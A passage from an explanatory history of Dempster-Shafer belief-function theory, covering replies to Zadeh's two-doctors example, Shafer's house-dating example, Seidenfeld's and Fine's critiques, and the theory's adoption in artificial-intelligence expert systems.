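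Cohen found Shafer's reply cogent but thought it missed the deeper problem. With discounts of 1 per cent for the first expert and 2 per cent for the second, the first expert's favoured hypothesis gets 0.66 and the second's gets 0.32, so a difference of one percentage point in trust makes one hypothesis about twice as credible as the other. With discounts of 29 and 30 per cent, the figures are 0.42 and 0.40, which seems more sensible. But Shafer wanted people to judge an expert's reliability as if they didn't know what the expert had said, so they couldn't use the experts' disagreement as a reason to raise the discounts. In ordinary life, a violent disagreement between two doctors is a good reason to trust both less. Cohen proposed keeping belief functions but adding a separate process to review the assumptions behind them when they conflict.

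Others have changed the model instead. Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that Zadeh had described the situation badly. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for statistical software, develops this reply by assuming only that at least one doctor is right. "Meningitis or concussion" then has a belief of 0.98, and the tumour has a plausibility of 0.02. *DSmT*, a paper that favours a rival combination rule, objects that Haenni also discounted the doctors because they disagreed, whereas Zadeh had stipulated that they were fully reliable. It argues that disagreement doesn't prove that either source is unreliable. That is true of two professors who grade the same student differently, but if two doctors each declare the other's diagnosis impossible, at least one of them is wrong unless the patient has a tumour.

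Smets, who distinguished belief from betting, proposed leaving out the rescaling. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains that he allowed for an "open world", in which the truth may lie outside the frame. The patient might have a fourth disease, for example. Without rescaling, the tumour keeps its 0.0001, and the other 0.9999 stays on the empty set as a sign that something is wrong. This prevents false certainty in the doctor's beliefs. But Smets's betting probabilities exclude the empty set and rescale the rest, so a doctor who had to bet would still bet everything on the tumour.

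A stricter proposal is to refuse to combine some evidence. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, picture a table with a row for each member of a population and a column for each source. They allow combination only if such a table could produce both sources' numbers without a contradiction in any row. The two doctors fail this test, because every row in which the first says "meningitis" contradicts the second. The two witnesses with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 also fail, since at least 40 per cent of the rows would have to contain both A and not-A. Under this test, the rule could not be used in many ordinary disputes, where people most want help weighing evidence.

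### Distinct bodies of evidence

Shafer allows belief functions to be combined only when they rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Suppose two newspapers print the same agency report, and each alone would justify a belief of 0.8 that the report is true. Dempster's rule would raise the combined belief to 0.96, although the second paper adds no evidence if it only copied the agency.

The frame must also include every question on which the items of evidence interact. In Shafer's burglary example, some evidence suggests an insider and some suggests a tall burglar. If an insider could have found a stool to stand on, the two items of evidence are connected, because the signs of height may show only that the burglar used the stool. The detective then has to add the use of a stool to her list of possibilities before she combines the evidence.

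Many readers wanted a definition of "distinct". Seidenfeld complained that Bayesian theory at least has a way to decide whether data are independent. Two items of evidence are independent under a hypothesis if the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities, and anyone with a full probability distribution can check this. Shafer had no comparable formula for deciding whether items of evidence are distinct.

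He answered that in everyday problems nobody has that distribution. People judge from their understanding of the evidence that two items are independent, and then they multiply, so the formula expresses a judgment they have already made. Shafer wrote in 1978 that both theories require the hypotheses to include any conjecture under which the items interact.

Bayesians can also handle two dependent items by estimating how probable the second is given the first. In the newspaper example, the second report was almost certain once the first had appeared, so it adds almost nothing. Shafer conceded that this option might make the Bayesian theory more powerful, but he said he had seen no example in which it was really needed. His own approach was to reorganize the evidence. The agency's reliability can be one item and each paper's accuracy in copying the agency's report another, which avoids counting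 the agency twice. This often works, though the user has to know where the dependence comes from. Shafer's answer also leaves the word "distinct" undefined, since it shows only that everyday Bayesian arguments rest on a similar judgment.

### Which part of the house came first?

Shafer tried both theories on his own house, in the country north of Lawrence, Kansas. Its older part had an east section with an oak floor and a west section with a concrete one, and he wanted to know which was built first. The partition between them mattered because it had probably been an outside wall when only one section existed. He had five items of evidence:

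| Evidence | What it supports | Degree of support |
|---|---|---|
| Builders would rarely waste an outside wall | The partition was the original outside wall | 0.8 |
| He could see no crack in the concrete | The partition rests on the concrete floor | 0.98 |
| The footing under the oak floor looked weak | That floor never supported an outside wall | 0.5 |
| Stubs in the attic looked like old rafters | A roof once covered only the concrete section | 0.8 |
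| A neighbour recalled a quarry office | The concrete section came first | 0.08 |

The last figure is the product of the 0.2 Shafer gave the neighbour's hesitant memory and the 0.4 he gave his own speculation that a quarry office would have had a concrete floor.

His frame started with three questions: which section came first, whether the partition rests on the concrete floor, and whether it was the original outside wall. The answers can combine in eight ways. He excluded the combination in which the oak section came first and its outside wall now rests on the concrete floor, since someone would have had to jack up the wall and pour concrete under it.

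The attic stubs and the neighbour's story each directly support the claim that the concrete section came first. The probability that both fail is 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.184. The other three items support the claim only in combination. If the partition rests on the concrete floor, and either it was the original outside wall or the oak floor never supported one, then the concrete section came first. This argument fails if the partition doesn't rest on the concrete floor (0.02), or if it does but neither of the other two items holds (0.98 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.098), for a total probability of 0.118. The belief that the concrete section came first is therefore 1 − 0.184 × 0.118, or about 0.98. None of the evidence favours the oak section, so the plausibility is 1 and no rescaling for conflict is needed.

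For the Bayesian analysis, Shafer assigned a prior probability of 0.96 to the partition being the original outside wall and divided the probability equally among the cases on each side. This gave the concrete section a prior of 0.66, although he had meant to be neutral. He then judged how much more likely each remaining item of evidence was under the hypotheses it favoured: 100 times for the missing crack, 2 for the footing, 100 for the stubs and 1.5 for the neighbour, which led to a result of 0.9998.

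The two results differ mainly because Shafer was more cautious about the outside wall and the attic stubs when he used belief functions. A belief of 0.8 that the partition was the outside wall left the other 0.2 uncommitted, whereas a Bayesian probability of 0.8 would have given 0.2 to the possibility that the wall had been replaced, which he thought far too high. He also wanted to allow for an explanation of the stubs that he hadn't thought of, but he couldn't turn that into a substantial probability of finding such stubs if they weren't old rafters.

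Most of the gap comes from the inputs. With 0.8 for the wall and a ratio of 5 to 1 for the stubs, the Bayesian calculation gives 0.99. Shafer preferred the belief-function analysis and found the Bayesian questions convoluted. But he had made both sets of judgments himself, when he was already "morally certain" that the concrete section came first. He acknowledged that the trouble with the Bayesian analysis might be "more the fault of the artist than of the Bayesian art".

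## How statisticians received the book and why artificial intelligence adopted it

The book's early critics included statisticians, philosophers and an engineer. Most were themselves dissatisfied with Bayesian theory and, as Shafer noted in 1981, welcomed an alternative. They were less happy that he had nothing like the Bayesian betting argument to explain what his numbers meant.

Terrence Fine's 1977 review in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* was sympathetic. Fine placed Shafer in a tradition going back to Leibniz, who at 19 wanted to grade legal proof on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine saw no good intellectual reason why mathematicians had neglected that tradition since Bernoulli. He also thought Shafer's vacuous belief function represented ignorance better than anything in ordinary probability theory, where, he wrote, the only options seem to be to take no position on an unknown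 quantity or to treat all its values as equally likely.

Fine's main complaint was that the book doesn't explain how to turn evidence into numbers. Shafer's "homely examples" illustrate the definitions, but they don't help a reader decide whether a piece of testimony deserves 0.8 or 0.6. Fine wondered if Shafer had left this out on purpose, since he closes the book by calling the task a challenge to "our astutest minds". But Fine still suspected that the mathematics had come too early, before anyone had a sound intuitive grasp of the problem. The coded messages Shafer introduced in 1981 only partly answered this complaint, because people still have to judge which of them their evidence resembles.

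Fine also disliked the rescaling in Dempster's rule, which Zadeh later criticized with his example of two doctors. Fine thought an ideal rule would not assign belief to an impossible proposition and then have to take it away. He admitted that this seemed less serious for conditioning, where the plausibility of A given B is simply Pl(A and B) / Pl(B).

He also observed that ordinary probabilities are an awkward limiting case in Shafer's system of weights. Suppose two witnesses contradict each other and each is reliable with probability 0.99. Dempster's rule gives each side a belief of 0.497 and leaves 0.005 uncommitted. Both testimonies would need infinite weight to give each side exactly 0.5 and leave nothing uncommitted. A Bayesian's even odds on a coin toss would then correspond to infinitely strong evidence both for heads and for tails.

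Fine noted that the book neither defines "distinct" evidence nor covers decisions, and he called its discussion of statistical inference flawed. But he recommended it as a lucid introduction to a neglected subject, and thought Shafer treated the relation between evidence and belief more carefully than the standard theory does.

### Likelihoods as degrees of belief

The method of inference Fine criticized was not Dempster's. When Dempster gave a paper to the Royal Statistical Society in 1968, the statistician John Aitchison pointed out in the discussion that, in Dempster's model, an observation can change the upper and lower probabilities of two hypotheses even when both make the observation equally probable.

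Suppose a bag contains either half red and half blue balls or half red and half green ones. A red ball is equally probable under both hypotheses. Dempster's model gives each colour a random number, with the three numbers distributed uniformly over all combinations that add up to 1. The ball drawn has the colour whose number is smallest relative to its share of the bag. So a red ball means that red's number is smaller than blue's if the bag is red and blue, and smaller than green's if the bag is red and green.

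The three numbers have six equally likely orderings. Red is lowest in two of them, which fit both hypotheses. One ordering fits only the red-and-blue bag, and one fits only the red-and-green bag. Red is highest in the other two, which fit neither, so the model discards them. Four orderings remain, so each hypothesis gets a belief of 1/4, and 1/2 stays uncommitted. Before the draw all belief was uncommitted, so a ball that favours neither hypothesis has halved the uncertainty.

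Denis Lindley, a leading Bayesian, raised Aitchison's objection when Shafer spoke at the University of Western Ontario in May 1973. Shafer recalls that he conceded the point and suggested that a simpler method might be preferable. He used that method in the book. It starts from the likelihood of each hypothesis, which is the probability it gives to the observed data, and sets

Pl(A) = highest likelihood of any hypothesis in A / highest likelihood of any hypothesis on the frame.

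As usual, Bel(A) = 1 − Pl(not A). The red ball now gives both hypotheses a plausibility of 1 and a belief of 0, as before the draw.

### Seidenfeld's coin

The simpler method had a problem of its own. Shafer pointed it out in the book with an example that Teddy Seidenfeld later used against him in *Statistical evidence and belief functions*. A bent coin's chance of heads is known to be either 0.9 or 0.3. Someone tosses it twice and gets heads, then tails.

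If we treat the two tosses as one observation, its likelihood is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the first hypothesis and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under the second. The plausibility of the first hypothesis is 0.09/0.21 = 3/7, and that of the second is 1. The belief in the first is therefore 0, and the belief in the second is 4/7.

We can also assess the tosses separately. The head gives 0.3 a plausibility of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3, and so supports 0.9 to degree 2/3. The tail gives 0.9 a plausibility of 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, and so supports 0.3 to degree 6/7. When Dempster's rule combines the two, the conflict is 2/3 × 6/7 = 4/7, and rescaling the rest gives a different answer:

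| | Belief in 0.9 | Belief in 0.3 | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses taken together | 0 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Tosses taken separately, then combined | 2/9 | 2/3 | 1/9 |

Shafer said that treating the observations separately has the advantage of being sensitive to conflict among them. He added that the plausibilities of the two hypotheses are in the ratio 3 to 7 either way.

A longer series of tosses makes the first comment easier to assess. Sixteen heads and nine tails are almost equally probable under the two hypotheses. Treating the tosses as a single piece of evidence gives beliefs of 0.06 and 0, which is close to having no evidence. Treating each toss as a separate piece of evidence gives 0.52 and 0.48, with almost no belief left uncommitted. The second result reflects the plentiful evidence on both sides, but a Bayesian with equal priors would get the same numbers, so after 25 tosses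 the belief function barely differs from a probability distribution.

Seidenfeld disagreed that exposing conflict was an advantage. The same coin tosses can be summarized in countless ways, such as the share of heads among every third toss or among the first ten. Each summary gives its own belief function, and combining more of them would reveal more conflict without any new data. Fisher had taught that data contain only a limited amount of information about a given question. For the coin, the number of tosses and the share of heads contain all of it, and a Bayesian who knows both can ignore the other summaries.

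### Two halves that say nothing

Seidenfeld's second example shows the opposite mistake, in which the combination loses information. Two instruments measure the same things, and each instrument's errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unknown quantity is the correlation between the errors, which is high if the instruments tend to err in the same direction. The data are pairs of errors, one from each instrument.

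If we split the data into the first instrument's errors and the second's, the probability of each list doesn't depend on the correlation, so each gives a vacuous belief function. Dempster's rule combines these into another vacuous belief function, and we have apparently learned nothing about the correlation.

Together, the lists can be very informative. All of the information is in how the errors match up, which neither list contains by itself. Suppose there are ten pairs, the squared errors of each instrument average 1, and the products of the paired errors average 0.9. The likelihood is then highest at a correlation of 0.9, and a correlation of 0 has a plausibility of only 0.19⁵, or about 0.00025.

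Seidenfeld blamed the combination rule, which multiplies the separate results without accounting for how probable one part of the data is given the other. He did not fault the likelihood method, because each list alone reveals nothing about the correlation.

Shafer had a defence in the book, where he limited the method to "physically independent observations". The ten pairs are independent of one another, so the rule may combine them pair by pair, but it may not combine the two lists, which are not independent. The same restriction excludes Seidenfeld's overlapping summaries of the coin tosses. The restriction doesn't resolve the problem with the original two tosses, which are independent and still give two answers.

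Seidenfeld replied that the restriction put Shafer at a disadvantage, because Bayesians can condition on dependent as well as independent data. His complaint that Shafer had no test for distinct evidence is also stronger for statistical data than for everyday evidence, because a statistical model supplies the probabilities needed to check whether data are independent.

Seidenfeld welcomed the theory's non-additive degrees of belief, provided he could read them as lower bounds on a set of probabilities, and was "at a loss to fully understand why" Shafer rejected that reading. He wanted to keep the theory's representation of ignorance but go back to conditioning.

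### Evidence for the statistical model

Shafer gave a fuller answer in a paper he read to the Royal Statistical Society in May 1982. *Belief Functions and Parametric Models*, which Yager and Liu reprint, starts from the fact that many belief functions are compatible with the same statistical model. A model specifies how probable the data are under each hypothesis, but it doesn't determine what to believe about the hypotheses after seeing the data. Shafer argued that the choice of belief function should depend on the reasons for believing the model.

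He distinguished several cases. If the model comes from a single known distribution of errors, as with a well-tested measuring instrument, we can still believe that distribution after taking the reading, as Fisher did. If we know only that the data are random, Dempster's original model may be appropriate. If the evidence for the model is scanty, it may justify only the likelihood method.

In a fourth case, separate studies support the different hypotheses. Philippe Smets had developed a method for this in his dissertation on medical diagnosis, where each disease has its own record of symptoms. He turned each record into a belief function that applies only if the patient has that disease, and combined them by Dempster's rule. If an observation has probability p1 under one hypothesis and p2 under the other, the belief in the first is

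p1(1 − p2) / [1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)].

For Seidenfeld's head and tail, p1 is 0.09 and p2 is 0.21, which gives beliefs of 0.25 in the first hypothesis and 0.68 in the second. Smets's method gives the same beliefs if we assess the tosses one at a time and then combine the results. Shafer included a proof that this always holds for independent observations, so the method avoids the discrepancy in the book. However, it suits only short lists of hypotheses, because adding more weakens the resulting beliefs.

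Shafer also wanted to use evidence too weak to support a full model. He invented a disease, ploxoma, with a virulent form and an ordinary one, and a blood test with three possible results:

- Among patients who died of the virulent form, the three results occurred 20, 20 and 60 per cent of the time.
- In a study of the ordinary form, 85 per cent of patients had the first result. The other 15 per cent had the second or third, which the test could not yet tell apart. Experts were only 75 per cent confident that the patients were representative.
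- Doctors believed that between 5 and 15 per cent of ploxoma patients had the virulent form.

A Bayesian would have to divide the 15 per cent between the second and third results and settle on a single prior. Shafer left the 15 per cent undivided, discounted the study by a quarter and began with a belief of 0.85 in the ordinary form and 0.05 in the virulent one, with 0.10 uncommitted. Belief in the ordinary form then rises from 0.85 to 0.965 given the first test result or to 0.918 given the second, and falls to 0.782 given the third.

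The paper makes the theory more flexible, but it also lets two statisticians with the same model and the same data reach different conclusions because they have different reasons for trusting the model. Bayesians with different priors disagree too, but they share a rule for using the data. Peter Walley, who had contributed to the discussion of Shafer's paper, worked out which belief functions allow Dempster's rule to combine independent observations correctly. He concluded that the rule is not generally suitable for this purpose in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence* (1987).

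Shafer came to see the 1982 paper as almost a farewell to mathematical statistics. He doubted that people ever have evidence that justifies a parametric model, and he preferred to analyse the evidence they do have.

### How artificial intelligence found the book

Few people used the theory in the 1970s. According to Shafer, only he, Dempster and Hung Nguyen published journal articles on it in that decade. Nguyen, who was working with Zadeh, related belief functions to the mathematics of random sets. When Shafer sent the second half of his dissertation to the *Annals of Probability*, the editor replied that the mathematics was probably fine but too few readers would be interested.

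The change came in August 1981, when three papers from California at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Vancouver recommended the theory in Shafer's book as a way for computers to reason under uncertainty. Jeff Barnett, of the aerospace company Northrop, called the approach the Dempster–Shafer theory. Tom Garvey's group at the research institute SRI called it evidential reasoning. Leonard Friedman, of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, called it plausible inference. Barnett's term became the usual one, and for years he apologized to Shafer for not putting Shafer's name first.

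All three groups had heard about the book from John Lowrance, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts who was using belief functions in his dissertation. He had toured the Californian laboratories in 1980 while looking for a job. Lowrance got his copy from Nils Nilsson, a visiting computer scientist from Stanford, who had received it from a colleague, Dick Duda. Shafer had spent most of the 1978–79 academic year at Stanford, which probably helped the book circulate there.

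### Why it suited expert systems

Artificial intelligence had new funding in the early 1980s, and much of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that solved problems by applying rules collected from specialists. Friedman suggested using belief functions in two of the best known, MYCIN for diagnosing infections and PROSPECTOR for finding mineral deposits.

A rule in such a program often points to a group of possibilities. A symptom may suggest liver disease, for example, without favouring hepatitis over cirrhosis. With belief functions, a programmer could assign 0.6 to the whole group and leave the other 0.4 uncommitted. A Bayesian program would also need a probability for each disease, and the specialist might have no basis for giving one. Programmers could also use discounting as a simple way to handle an unreliable source, and Dempster's rule to add new evidence in any order.

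The book's elementary mathematics also suited engineers. Shafer thinks it helped that he had left so much undone: "My rules seemed newly made up; others could make up some more."

Shafer has also credited the field's "adventurous and can-do spirit." Statisticians expected a numerical degree of belief to be either a frequency or a betting rate, and many objections to the book started from that expectation. People building expert systems were less concerned about this. Their enthusiasm is good evidence that the theory was convenient, but it did not resolve Seidenfeld's objections, which apply to a computer program as much as to a statistician.

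Programmers' most pressing problem was the amount of calculation. A frame with 20 diseases has more than a million subsets, and Dempster's rule may have to handle all of them. In 1985 Jean Gordon and Edward Shortliffe at Stanford published an approximate method for diseases arranged in a tree, with broad categories branching into narrower ones. Shafer realized the approximation was unnecessary, and he and a student, Roger Logan, worked out an exact method. He and Prakash Shenoy, a colleague at Kansas, then found a more general way to break a large problem into small local calculations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl was developing a similar scheme for Bayesian probabilities, which turned out to be a special case of theirs.

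Shafer also worked with Raj Srivastava on financial auditing, which suited the theory well because auditors have to combine many kinds of evidence, most of which don't come with a statistical model. Lowrance later built a system for structuring arguments, which American intelligence agencies used widely.

Because the book seemed self-contained, many people who took it up in the late 1980s didn't know what Shafer and his critics had written about it a few years earlier, and they raised the same questions.

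### The theory's standing today

Belief functions remain in use mainly in engineering and computing. Pichon's (2025) lecture *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, given at a school on the subject in Granada, lists applications in information fusion (merging data from several sources), machine learning, reliability and risk analysis. Belief functions have not displaced Bayesian methods in artificial intelligence. By 2016, Shafer saw researchers in that field discussing computation more than foundations.

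The theory has had much less success in statistics. Dempster and Shafer acknowledged in their foreword to the collection by Yager and Liu that mathematical statisticians had largely not accepted it. But by 2016 Shafer saw some renewed interest, because Bayesians were having trouble with models with huge numbers of parameters. A prior that looks neutral about some parameters can strongly favor certain values of others. A few statisticians, including Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu, had returned to ideas from Fisher and Dempster to avoid this problem.
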